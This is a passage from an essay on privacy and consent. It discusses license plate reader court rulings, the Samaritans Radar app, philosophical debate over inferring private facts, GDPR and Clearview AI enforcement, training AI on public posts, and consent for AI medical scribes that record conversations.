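Most earlier courts had agreed. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough* (2024) describes a 2024 case in which the police had found only three photographs of a man's car in 30 days, and the court limited its ruling to those facts. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), an Ohio judge held that plate readers weren't comparable to cell-site records, but thought that systems like Flock's pointed toward a different kind of surveillance from ordinary security cameras. Flock Safety's *Automated license plate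 readers and the Fourth Amendment* calls the company's product a traditional investigative aid that can't continuously follow a person. Wheeler's *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant* (2026) disagrees. Wheeler regularly works with police departments, but he was also an expert witness for the Norfolk plaintiffs.

### After *Chatrie*

The Norfolk ruling came five months before *Chatrie* and was on appeal in October 2026. By then other judges had begun to apply *Chatrie*. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a Mississippi judge cited it in August when he struck down "tower dumps", in which the police get the records of every phone that used a particular cell tower. In September, Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) reported a ruling for the police on plate readers.

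On October 1, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma ruled the other way. A sheriff's deputy had seen Melisa Kyle change lanes without signaling, and because her car had a California plate, he looked it up in Flock's national database. He found more than 50 sightings over a month in several states, questioned her about her travels, then searched the car and found methamphetamine. Hill threw out the evidence. She answered the public-roads argument by noting that phones also move through public places where people can see their owners. She also objected that the system records every passing car and keeps the records for police to use whenever they want.

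In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found that reasoning unpersuasive. In his view, the database gives "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time", and a judge must rule on what the system does now, not on what it might become (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). But Tokson (2026) argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases point toward such cameras being unconstitutional.

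Lewis is right that a court shouldn't punish Flock for cameras it hasn't built, but Hill's account of what happened to Kyle doesn't rely on predictions. A deputy with no reason to suspect her of drug trafficking typed in her plate and got a list of where her car had been seen over a month. To get the same list from human observers, he would have needed officers in several states who had noticed her car and written it down. I think that difference in effort matters more than the gaps between sightings, though a judge who reads *Carpenter* as protecting only a near-complete record can reasonably disagree.

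### Where to draw the line

Kerr has been the best-known critic of the mosaic theory since 2012, when he urged courts to reject it. Judges had traditionally asked whether each step the police took was a search. If several steps that are not searches individually can together count as one, he argued, judges have to decide how long surveillance can last before it becomes a search, which methods to count together, and whether the search happens when the police collect the information or when they analyze it.

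He applied the objection to Flock in an October 2026 lecture. According to Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), he sees two coherent positions: using the cameras is always a search, or using them on public roads never is. Most people will want a rule in between, but he thinks every such rule is awkward. If the law depended on how many cameras a town had, the police would install just fewer than the limit. If it depended on combining information from different cameras, judges would have to decide when ordinary detective work, which is largely combining information, becomes unconstitutional.

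In *Jones*, Alito had argued that a court could find four weeks of tracking too long without saying exactly where the limit was, and that police who weren't sure could get a warrant. In *Carpenter*, the Court held that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search, and it didn't decide about shorter periods. Critics called this arbitrary. Many laws contain arbitrary numbers, such as speed limits and voting ages, but legislators can simply pick a number, so the complaint has more force against judges. Alito has long preferred to leave surveillance rules to legislatures.

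Kagan responded in *Chatrie* by protecting the data no matter how few hours it covers. When the government proposed a grace period of some hours, she asked whether an officer limited to six hours could request the morning's data, wait half an hour and request the afternoon's. Without a minimum, officers gain nothing by splitting requests this way. Kerr's brief had also urged the Court not to let the short duration decide the matter. Alito answered that Kagan had only replaced one difficulty with another, since courts must now decide which kinds of data get this protection instead of how many hours of data do.

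His point is fair, but police officers can probably sort kinds of data more easily than they can add up observations, because they know before starting whether they are asking for phone locations. Towns that stop just short of a limit on cameras would at least have fewer cameras.

### Two hours and the mosaic

It is hard to call two hours of movements a mosaic. Under the original mosaic theory, the police search someone when they combine enough pieces of information to reveal something the pieces don't reveal separately. Chatrie's two hours revealed that he had been near a robbery and then left, which a witness on the corner could have reported. If the theory were the only reason to protect people's movements, Alito would have been right about this case.

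Stanford Law School's *In Lillick Chair Lecture, Orin Kerr Examines the Fourth Amendment Challenges* (2026) reports Kerr's explanation that the Court shifted its attention from what the police learned to what the technology can do. I think this is mostly right, but aggregation still matters to the reasoning. It now happens earlier, when the company builds the database. Kagan objected to two hours of data because they came from a record of everything, and a company can produce such a record only by collecting and keeping many separate observations. She would presumably have objected less to a shopkeeper's memory of Chatrie walking past.

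*Chatrie* therefore replaces aggregation as the test of whether the police have gone too far, while keeping it as part of the reason for the rule. In the license plate cases, the man with three photographs in 30 days clearly loses under the older aggregation theory. He has a much better case if the test is what database the police can search, since the officer who found three photographs could just as easily have found 300. Hill's ruling is closer to the older theory, because she stressed how long the records went back. A court that fully adopted Kagan's reasoning would have to consider whether looking up a single sighting is also a search. It would then have to address the part of her opinion that distinguishes *Knotts* because Location History isn't confined to public roads.

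### What a driver has agreed to

None of these rulings depends on consent in the sense that matters for Ana and the trainee. A judge normally can't consent on Ana's behalf, but can issue a warrant for her phone's location even if she objects. The courts are deciding when the government must justify itself to someone outside the police. Their rulings also bind only the government. After *Chatrie*, a company in Google's position may still keep a record of its users' movements, and Flock sells cameras to neighborhood groups as well as to the police.

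Some of the reasons for these rulings apply only to the state, which can arrest people and has often been tempted to watch its critics. The argument from cost applies more widely, because a jealous former partner or an insurance investigator also used to find it too expensive to follow someone for a month. The Reason Foundation mentions a Kansas police chief who used plate readers to stalk his ex-girlfriend. He had access through his job, but his purpose was private, and she would have been no safer if he had bought the same records from a company.

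Being visible on the road is also poor evidence that a driver has permitted any of this. Coin Center's *Flock is different* points out that people can leave a phone at home or turn off its tracking, whereas the law requires them to display a license plate. Ana shows hers to everyone because she has to. Other drivers are free to read it, as they would be anyway, but displaying it doesn't show whether she accepts a searchable list of where she has been.

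Each entry on the list records only what people were free to see, as a defender of the parity view can still point out, and the same was true of the arrest records in 1989. But the freedom to look at a car was never very dangerous to its driver, partly because people could do so little with it. If Ana's clinic put a plate reader in its parking lot, none of these rulings would stop it from recording how often her brother drove her there. The clinic would still owe them a better reason for keeping the list than that anyone could have watched from the parking lot.

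## Does making something public permit machines to process it?

Ana has to display her license plate, but she chooses what to post online, and she knows that strangers can read a public post about her brother's drinking. A defender of the parity view can argue that software may also read the post and draw any conclusion that a human reader could.

The charity Samaritans, which runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, reasoned in much this way in 2014 when it launched an app called Radar. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) describes how people who signed up got an alert whenever someone they followed posted a public tweet that suggested the person was struggling. Samaritans did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned or ask for their consent. It said that the app used only public tweets, so "user privacy is not an issue". Critics started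 a petition within days, and the charity permanently took Radar offline nine days after the launch.

Radar is a difficult case for anyone who rejects the parity view, because a friend who noticed the same tweet and called its author would be acting kindly.

### Facts that others work out

Rumbold and Wilson's main opponent is Thomson, who held that people can waive their right to privacy without meaning to, for example by leaving a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it. They take her view to imply that someone who waives the right over a picture also waives it over anything a viewer can infer from the picture. Their own argument runs as follows:

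1. People waive a right only if they intend to.
2. Someone who intends to publish one fact may not intend to publish a second fact that others can infer from it.
3. So publishing the first fact doesn't by itself waive the right to privacy over the second.

To support the first premise, Rumbold and Wilson imagine a man who goes on vacation and gives his neighbor a key so that the neighbor can water the garden. The key also gives access to the swimming pool, but a neighbor who swims there against the owner's wishes still violates his property right. Their main example for the second premise is Annabel, an actress who wants to keep a rare genetic disorder private. She posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research, without realizing that it reveals the disorder. A researcher called Brian discovers the disorder from her DNA and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think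 he violates her right to privacy, although she published the DNA on purpose.

The two views give different answers in three of these five cases:

| How the information gets out | Example | Thomson, as Rumbold and Wilson read her | Rumbold and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana publishes it on purpose | She posts that she runs on Sundays | Right waived | Right waived |
| Ana publishes it by accident | Her photo of a cake also shows a prescription | Right waived | Right kept |
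| Others infer it, as she intended | A photo of her with a medal shows that she finished a race | Right waived | Right waived |
| Others infer it from something she published on purpose, but she didn't intend them to | Software concludes from her posts that she is depressed | Right waived | Right kept |
| Others infer it from something she published by accident | A pharmacist works out her illness from the prescription | Right waived | Right kept |

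Ordinary life would be impossible if every inference in the last two rows were wrong, so Rumbold and Wilson limit the duty. It covers only facts that someone has reason to think were private and that the person they concern would want to keep private. Brian may therefore publish Annabel's eye color. The duty also doesn't apply when people can't help drawing a conclusion, as when they taste a friend's cooking and realize he never went to chef school. Other considerations can also outweigh the duty. Telling the family that a sister has lost her job infringes her right, but it may be justified if they can help her.

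On this view, people who analyze public data shouldn't extract or disclose anything they have reason to think its subject wanted private. Rumbold and Wilson would allow a program that detects flu from tweets, because people don't usually hide the flu and those who tweet about a cough seem relaxed about it. They wouldn't allow one that detects suicidal thoughts. They wrote before Covid-19 made infection something that could keep a person from working or traveling, so even the flu program might need reconsidering.

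Their verdict on Radar doesn't follow easily from their theory. If helping a sister who has lost her job can justify an infringement, preventing a suicide surely can. A better objection might be that Radar sent its alerts to any follower who signed up, including one who wished harm to the person who wrote the post.

### Can there be a duty not to draw a conclusion?

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite position. His Inference Principle holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't know that this means his kidneys are failing, and he wouldn't want Tom to know. Tom infers it from what he learned in a textbook. Tom seems to have done nothing wrong, since Smith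 told him about the dialysis and anyone may read the textbook.

Mainz also thinks that if Tom violated Smith's right, he did so just by having a thought, which few philosophers would accept. Rumbold and Wilson come close to accepting it. In their example, Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and deduces her disorder from her stories. They concede that he infringes her right by trying to deduce it, even if he tells nobody.

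Mainz argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view leads to absurd duties. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck nearly always vote Republican, and that his new neighbor Jones keeps his politics private. Tim also knows that if he learns Jones drives that truck, he won't be able to help inferring that Jones votes Republican. Tim then seems to have some duty to look away when Jones pulls in, and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts bragging about the truck. Rumbold and Wilson can't reply that the inference is unavoidable, because Tim can avoid it by not finding out what Jones drives.

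Nobody should have to avoid inferences they can't help making, but Samaritans could have avoided all of Radar's by not building the app. Mainz expects this reply and says that his argument doesn't depend on what people can help thinking. In another version of the example, Tim has a computer predict Jones's vote, and Mainz still sees no violation. The case for machine inference then rests on his other idea, that a series of legitimate steps can't lead to an illegitimate result.

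That idea is open to doubt. Five justices in *Jones* thought a month of tracking intruded on a driver's privacy, although anyone on the road could have made each observation. Mainz also says that waiving privacy over a piece of information waives it over whatever follows from that information. O'Neill's Alder Hey example counts against this, since the parents' consent to removing tissue didn't cover removing organs. Mainz could answer that drawing a conclusion, unlike removing an organ, never needed permission, but he would be assuming the point in dispute.

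Annabel's case also supports Rumbold and Wilson less than it seems to. Brian both infers her disorder and tells the newspapers, and most people's sense that he wronged her probably comes from his telling the newspapers, whereas the Inference Principle covers only the inference. Mainz likewise accepts that a company may act wrongly in how it uses an inference, for example to manipulate voters, and that his principle doesn't protect inferences from illegitimately obtained data. He could therefore object to an insurer raising Ana's premium because of her posts, but not to its working out that her family drinks.

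Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, takes a middle position. He thinks people can lose a privacy right through carelessness, even if they didn't intend to. This happens if they should have seen the risk and took no reasonable precautions, and it would be unfair to make others act as though the right still existed. A person who keeps sending intimate e-mails to mistyped addresses can't expect every stranger to avoid reading them. But Hanin holds that losing the right over a post doesn't mean losing it over everything others can infer from the post, especially when the inference is sensitive and hard to predict.

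This seems the most sensible of the three views for old posts. Someone who complained about a hangover on a forum in 2010 could hardly have foreseen that a language model would infer her health from it, so she wasn't careless. The view protects people less as they learn what software can do, because someone who posts the same thing now has had more warning. Hanin's condition about fairness helps here, because ignoring a loud argument next door takes effort, while a company that doesn't search a million accounts only gives up something it wanted to do.

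Hanin also worries about minorities. Rumbold and Wilson discuss an English villager who shares a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair uncovered, without knowing that she would object. In their view, he violates no right. Hanin thinks he does, though he is blameless and may owe her only an apology. A program that processes everyone's photographs under one rule about what is sensitive will repeat the villager's mistake many times.

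### Public data under European law

In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove gives a practical reason for regulating inference. He points out that generating new data about people blurs the line between collecting data and processing it, which lets companies get around many privacy protections. If an insurer may not ask Ana about her drinking but may infer it from her posts, the ban on asking does little to protect her privacy.

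The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) avoids part of this problem because it covers any information about an identifiable person, whether secret or public. A controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) needs a legal ground for each use. One ground is consent, which must be specific, informed, freely given and unambiguous. Ana's decision to post publicly doesn't qualify because it isn't specific to any company or purpose. Another ground is "legitimate interest", which lets a controller process data without consent if the processing is necessary for a legitimate aim and the person's interests and rights don't outweigh that aim.

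Under the rule of purpose limitation, a controller that collected data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. To judge compatibility, the controller has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect people. The rule matters most for companies that already hold the data, such as the platform where Ana posted. An outside company that copies her post is collecting it for its own purpose from the start and has to justify that purpose.

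The GDPR bans controllers from processing sensitive data, including data about health, sexual orientation and political opinions, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The privacy group noyb explains in *CJEU: Meta must "minimise" use of personal data for ads* that lawmakers assumed such a person had agreed to the use. The exception lifts only this special ban, so the controller still needs an ordinary legal ground for processing the data. It also applies only to data that people publish about themselves, so it would not cover a post by Ana about her brother's health.

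Under European law, a picture of someone's face is personal data. It becomes *biometric* data only if software processes it by special technical means that allow identification, and biometric data are sensitive when used to identify someone. A company that turns a street photographer's picture of a crowd into face templates is therefore handling biometric data, even though the photographer who posted it was not. On this point, European law is incompatible with the parity view, because the legal status of the data depends on what the machine does to the picture.

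### Schrems v. Meta

Schrems brought the leading case on the public-data exception against Meta, which owns Facebook. The Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch summarizes the facts. Meta used tools on other companies' websites to track who visited, including on the sites of political parties and sites for a gay audience. Schrems received advertisements for an Austrian politician and others aimed at gay people. He later mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion while criticizing Facebook's use of personal data. The public could get tickets, the organizers streamed the event, and a recording went on YouTube. An Austrian court asked the EU's highest court whether his statement allowed Meta to process data about his sexual orientation.

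In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Schrems's statement about his sexual orientation did not authorize Meta to process *other* data on the subject, such as data from partner websites and apps, to show him personalized advertising. According to datenrecht.ch, the Court reasoned that the exception for manifestly public data is narrow, and that people who make one piece of information about their sexual orientation public don't lose protection for the rest. Making that information public does not amount to consent either. BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads* reports that the Court left it to the Austrian judges to decide whether the remark itself was manifestly public.

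The ruling separates a fact from the evidence for it. A record of the websites Schrems visited reveals more than his statement at the panel that he is gay, including when he visited them and perhaps what he was looking for. A judge who compared only the information, as the plurality did in *White*, might have concluded that he had nothing left to protect, because everyone at the panel learned he is gay. Rumbold and Wilson could reach the same result as the ruling, since Schrems waived his right only over the fact he announced, not over browsing he had never made public.

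The Court also held that Meta may not combine and analyze all the data it obtains about a person for advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. This part of the ruling limits how much a company may do with a person's data, whether or not the data were secret, and even when the company has a legal ground for using some of them.

The judges did not rule out Meta's use of the panel remark itself. Schrems would have had a weaker case against a company that had copied only the YouTube recording, which is the kind of case Clearview AI presents.

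### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, built its business from photographs that anyone could see. Its software collected them from social media, news sites and other web pages, stored each one with the address of its page, and computed a face template for every face. A police officer who uploads a picture of a suspect gets back similar faces and links to the pages where they appeared, which often give a name. By early 2020 Clearview had about three billion images, and it has since collected tens of billions. If a cousin of Ana's once posted a wedding picture that showed Ana's brother, Clearview may have it.

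Clearview's defense is a version of the parity view. The company says it collects only public pictures, much as Google does, and that a detective may look at those pictures without asking permission. In the United States, it adds that the First Amendment protects its right to gather and analyze public information. It also points to good results. In Florida, a man was charged with killing his friend in a car crash. He said he had been the passenger, but nobody could find the stranger who had pulled him out. His lawyers used Clearview to identify the stranger from police video, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

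The comparison of Clearview with Google is stronger than the comparison with a detective. A detective can't name a stranger just by looking at his picture, so permission to look gives her little of what Clearview sells. Google, like Clearview, copies pages without asking and makes them easy to search. If Clearview needs consent from everyone it indexes, a search engine seems to need it too.

Data protection authorities in the European Union have been the least sympathetic to Clearview. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They held that Clearview had no legal ground for creating face templates, and that a picture being publicly visible didn't give it permission to create one. Clearview replied that it had no customers or offices in the EU and wasn't subject to the GDPR, and the authorities have had great difficulty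 collecting the money. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet. The ban applies regardless of how a company weighs its interests against those of the people in the pictures.

In the United Kingdom, the dispute over Clearview has so far been mostly about jurisdiction. The data protection regulator fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because Clearview by then served only foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal considered outside the law's reach. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that a private company doesn't gain a foreign state's exemption by selling to it, and that collecting and indexing people's pictures for later searches can count as monitoring their behavior. It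 sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which had yet to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules.

**Canada.** Privacy commissioners concluded in 2021 that Clearview had carried out mass surveillance without consent, and three provinces ordered it to stop and to delete what it had collected. A judge in British Columbia upheld that province's order in 2024. Alberta's law let companies use "publicly available" information without consent, but its regulations gave magazines, books and newspapers as examples of publications, and the commissioner had reasonably read them as excluding social media. In May 2025 a judge in Alberta held that this exclusion limited freedom of expression too much, because it would also forbid an ordinary search engine from indexing the web without everyone's consent. He struck out the examples, so that "publication" could cover anything people intentionally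 post for the public. Clearview still lost, because Alberta's law also requires a reasonable purpose and the judge accepted the commissioner's finding that Clearview didn't have one.

Illinois law requires companies to get written permission before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, but not before they collect a photograph. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law in 2020. A state judge accepted that the First Amendment gave Clearview's activity some protection, but thought the state could still require consent, and let the case go ahead. Clearview settled in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies and individuals anywhere in the country, and not to serve Illinois police for five years. It may still serve police elsewhere. In a separate group of lawsuits, a federal judge approved a settlement in 2025 that gives the people whose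 faces Clearview collected a claim to 23 percent of the company's value, so they gain if it succeeds.

Alberta's solution seems the best answer to the comparison with Google, because a court can apply it without pretending that the two companies collect different things. It allows public posts to be copied, but only for a reasonable purpose. Its weakness is that "reasonable purpose" gives judges and regulators wide discretion. The test in Illinois and the EU is whether a company has turned a picture into a template. That is easier to check, but it wouldn't have covered Radar, which used only text.

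### Training on public posts

A company that trains a language model on Ana's posts usually wants patterns of language that it can find only in a huge number of people's writing, not information about Ana. Under Rumbold and Wilson's rule, training is therefore easier to defend than Radar, as long as the model doesn't later repeat or reveal something that Ana wanted to keep private. Companies can't guarantee that it won't, because models sometimes memorize passages of their training data, and some can infer personal details from text.

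Meta announced that from May 27, 2025 it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU unless they objected. A German consumer association asked Cologne's higher regional court for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on May 23 because, after a summary review, it thought that Meta had a legitimate interest in training, that no less intrusive method would work as effectively, and that users' interests didn't outweigh Meta's. The judges took into account that the posts were already open to everyone, that Meta would remove details such as full names and e-mail addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private.

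The Cologne judges relied on legitimate interest, which is a ground for acting without consent, and didn't say that users had consented. An opt-out lets people object to a use that the law already permits, so a user who ignores Meta's notice hasn't given permission, and Meta doesn't need to claim that she has. This reasoning is more honest than a theory of implied consent, though it may not comfort the many Twitter users who told researchers that they wanted to be asked.

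The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had taken a similar but more cautious position in December 2024. It said that legitimate interest can justify training a model, but only after a case-by-case assessment. Regulators should ask whether people could reasonably have expected the use, and a post being public isn't enough to show that they could. Someone who joined Facebook in 2008 to share vacation pictures, for example, had no reason to think about language models. The Board suggested that offering an opt-out could help a company's case, particularly if people could opt out before training began and without giving a reason.

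### The EU's proposed change

Companies want this position written into law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One new article, 88c, would have recognized the development and operation of AI as a legitimate interest under the GDPR. The EU's two data protection bodies supported the idea in February 2026 if lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). In April, though, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, opposed the article. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, proved premature.

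Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that by June the draft had moved much of the reform into recitals, which explain a law but aren't binding as its articles are. In September, industry groups objected in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital wouldn't give businesses enough certainty and that countries might interpret it differently. On October 21 the member states agreed on a common position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that restored the article as 88bis.

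The new text would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that many providers already rely on this ground, but that its use has been legally contested. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), people would keep their right to object. The text is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions then have to negotiate a final text with the Commission.

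Schrems calls the plan a "digital expropriation". noyb (2026), in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"*, argues that it would make almost any use of personal data lawful in the context of AI, including old chats and data about people who were never a company's customers. It adds that the proposal's mention of a right to object changes nothing, because people already have that right. noyb may overstate the proposal's effect, since legitimate interest normally gives way when a person's own interests outweigh it. Whether that test would still have any force depends on the final wording and on the courts. But noyb is right that the proposal isn't limited to public posts. A person who accepts that strangers may read her tweets hasn't accepted anything similar about her private messages, so arguments that rely on data being public can't justify the whole article.

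### The case for open use

The best reason to let machines process public posts without each author's consent is that much useful work would otherwise be impossible. Researchers studying how a rumor or a disease spreads can't get consent from millions of people, and those who refused might differ from those who agreed in ways that bias the results. Search engines also couldn't work if they needed everyone's consent, as the Alberta judge recognized. A journalist checking whether a politician deleted an embarrassing statement needs an archive that saved it without the politician's permission.

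These arguments support some uses much better than others. A study of how a disease spreads can usually report totals without naming anyone, whereas Clearview's product is useful only because it identifies particular people. Rumbold and Wilson leave open whether analyzing data in bulk, without trying to identify anyone, violates a right. If it doesn't, a rule could stop Radar from sending its alerts and still let researchers keep most of what they need.

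The effect on competition is harder to assess. Industry groups say that unclear rules hold back European AI. A strict consent rule could also favor the largest platforms, which can ask hundreds of millions of users for consent, while a start-up has only the open web. noyb predicts instead that the new article would mostly help American companies that have spent decades collecting personal data. Both views could be right, because free access to public pages helps newcomers, and free reuse of a company's own stored data helps the companies that already have the most. Article 88bis would allow both kinds of use. Lawmakers who care mainly about competition could permit only the use of public pages.

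An opt-out does little for people who appear in someone else's posts. If Ana leaves her post about her brother public and doesn't object, Meta may train on it. The Cologne court thought that the special ban on processing sensitive data wouldn't take effect in such cases until the person described asked Meta to remove the data. Her brother would first have to find out what she wrote, and he may not have an account.

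## Who can agree on behalf of the other people present?

Suppose the clinic now asks Ana before it turns on the scribe, and she agrees, fully understanding what the program does. By Healey's reasoning, she has given up only her own complaint. Her husband, sitting next to her, hasn't said anything about his voice. Her brother isn't there to agree, though the most sensitive thing she says all morning is about him.

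### Information about several people

Solon Barocas and Karen Levy use the term "privacy dependencies" for the ways in which one person's privacy depends on what other people do and disclose. In *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), they describe three:

- Ties. An observer learns about someone through relatives, friends or other associates, as the doctor learns about the brother from Ana. In 2018 police in California identified the Golden State Killer after finding distant relatives of his on a genealogy website.
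- Similarities. An observer who knows a fact about some people infers it about others who resemble them.
- Differences. What other people reveal makes someone stand out. If careful drivers let an insurer track them in return for a discount, the insurer may suspect anyone who refuses.

In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Barocas and Nissenbaum argued that a minority who agree to share something can expose everyone else, because of similarities between people. They called this the "tyranny of the minority". One of their examples is the retailer Target, where some customers joined a baby registry and gave their due dates. Target's analysts found which of these women's purchases predicted pregnancy, then used them to estimate which other shoppers were pregnant. Those shoppers couldn't have prevented this by staying off the registry. In a 2010 study of Facebook profiles,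 Alan Mislove and colleagues could infer certain details about the remaining users when only 20 percent had revealed them.

A scribe's supplier could similarly learn from consenting patients' recordings that certain ways of speaking go with heavy drinking, then apply that finding to a patient who had refused to let it train on hers.

The minority did not need everyone's permission. Smokers who joined medical studies revealed the risks that all smokers run, and few people think the others should have had a veto. The shoppers' better complaint is that Target applied the pattern to them individually. Target needed their purchase records to do this, so a person who withholds her own data still gains some protection.

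Ties are harder, because the fact itself concerns two people. One rule would require everyone a fact concerns to agree before anyone passes it on. Ana would then need her brother's permission to give her own family history, and asking him would reveal that she was discussing his drinking with her doctor. The opposite rule would let any one of them release the fact to anybody, so a cousin with a grudge could sell the story to her brother's employer.

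Doctors have always written down what patients say about their relatives and kept it confidential. This is a good argument for the parity view. If the doctor may type "brother drinks heavily" without asking the brother, it is hard to see why a program that drafts the same line for the same file should need the brother's consent. His complaint would have to be about something the doctor's typing doesn't involve, such as a supplier keeping the recording or using it for its own product.

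### One party or all parties

Under the US federal Wiretap Act, a person may record a conversation if at least one party to it consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort. The consenting party can be the person recording. Most states have the same rule, but about a dozen, including California, Florida and Washington, generally require everyone's consent for private conversations.

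The two rules would give these results at the clinic, leaving aside medical confidentiality and other laws:

| What happens | One-party rule | All-party rule |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor records the appointment and tells nobody | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Ana agrees, but nobody asks her husband, who is talking too | Allowed | Not allowed |
| The doctor leaves the room and deliberately keeps recording Ana and her husband | Not allowed | Not allowed |
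| Everyone in the room agrees, and Ana talks about her brother | Allowed | Allowed |

Even an all-party consent law protects only the people in the conversation. It would protect a husband who said nothing more revealing than "yes, Tuesdays are fine", but the brother has no say under either rule.

California's courts have treated an unannounced machine and an unannounced person alike. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a lawyer listened on a phone extension, at a woman's request, while she talked to her husband. The state's Supreme Court let the husband sue. It distinguished a listener who later repeats a conversation from a second listener who hears it live, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". This doesn't help a clinic that has asked only about the trainee, because it treats the program like a second person whom nobody mentioned.

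In 2006 the same court decided which state's rule applies when the parties are in different states. Brokers in Georgia, a one-party state, had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. The court applied California's rule, but said a business can comply by telling everyone at the start of the call that it will record. Someone who hears this and keeps talking has agreed, at least if hanging up is a realistic option.

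### When the software has its own uses for the call

An announcement that a company records its calls may not cover another company that supplies the software. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called customer service at companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google over a product that transcribes calls and suggests replies to the human agent. They said they hadn't known Google was involved.

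The case fell under a part of California's law that forbids outsiders to listen in without everyone's consent. A company can't eavesdrop on a call it is a party to, so the question was whether Google was an outsider or just part of the equipment. Some federal judges in California had compared suppliers like Google to the maker of a tape recorder, as long as they use what they collect only for their client. Others had asked whether the supplier is *capable* of using it for its own purposes.

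In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin took the second approach and refused to dismiss the suit. The plaintiffs had alleged that Google could use their calls to improve its AI models. Google answered that its contracts didn't let it do so without permission from its business customers, but Lin held that capability was enough. The ruling didn't decide whether Google had broken the law.

Lin's test is easy to apply to a company whose terms reserve a right to use the data, but it could cover too many suppliers, because almost any supplier that handles readable speech on its own servers could use that speech for something. The test has the same weakness as Blackmun's reasoning in *Smith*, since it treats a captioning service that deletes every word like one that keeps them all. A test of what the supplier actually does would be fairer, but callers can rarely find that out before they sue, which is a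 practical argument for Lin's test.

In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued the company behind Otter, a program that joins online meetings and transcribes them. He didn't have an Otter account, but the program had recorded a Zoom meeting he was in. His complaint alleged that Otter seeks permission from the host at most, not from everyone in the meeting, and uses the recordings to train its speech recognition. It also alleged that the company leaves its customers to get any permission the law requires. Others filed similar suits, and the federal court in San Jose combined them.

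If those allegations are right, the host could at most agree to the use of the host's own words. A colleague who sees "Otter" in the list of participants may realize that someone wants a transcript. That is some evidence that she agrees to a transcript, particularly if she has used such programs herself, but little evidence that she agrees to training. She may also be unable to leave a meeting that her manager has called.

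### Asking in the consulting room

Clinics that use AI scribes mostly rely on the doctor to ask for consent, and CTRC's guide for California extends the request to anyone else in the room. Whether patients agree depends a good deal on how much the doctor explains. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation* included 103 patients. About 82 percent were willing to consent when they had only basic information, compared with about 55 percent when they had details of the AI's features, data storage and company involvement.

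So a doctor who says "I'm using a program to help with my notes, is that all right?" will probably get a yes from some patients who would refuse if they knew more. The study doesn't show which details put them off. Some, such as a supplier's access to the recording, affect what patients are permitting, while others may only have made an unfamiliar program sound alarming. A longer explanation would also take time from a short appointment. But the drop is large enough that a clinic shouldn't take a high rate of agreement as proof that patients know what they have accepted.

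In November 2025 a patient named Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a large hospital group in San Diego, on behalf of himself and other patients over its use of a scribe made by Abridge. He said that the clinic had recorded his appointment that July without asking him, and that he found out from his visit notes. According to his complaint, the notes included a statement that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.

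If Saucedo's account is accurate, the failure to ask is the simpler wrong. The false statement in the notes is in some ways worse, because a clinic would normally use it to prove consent. On Dougherty's evidential account, the evidence that matters is what the patient said or did, and a sentence that appears in every note regardless of what happened in the room isn't evidence of that.

The doctor can ask Ana's husband for consent in a few seconds. If he refuses, he can step outside or the doctor can turn off the program, though he may feel pressure to go along with Ana's decision. The clinic can't ask her brother without betraying her confidence. European data protection law excuses a controller from notifying someone about data it got from another person when professional secrecy requires it to keep the data confidential. Without the brother's consent, the clinic has to justify the note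 by Ana's need for care. That need justifies recording a line of family history, but not using her description of him to develop a commercial product.

### NameTag

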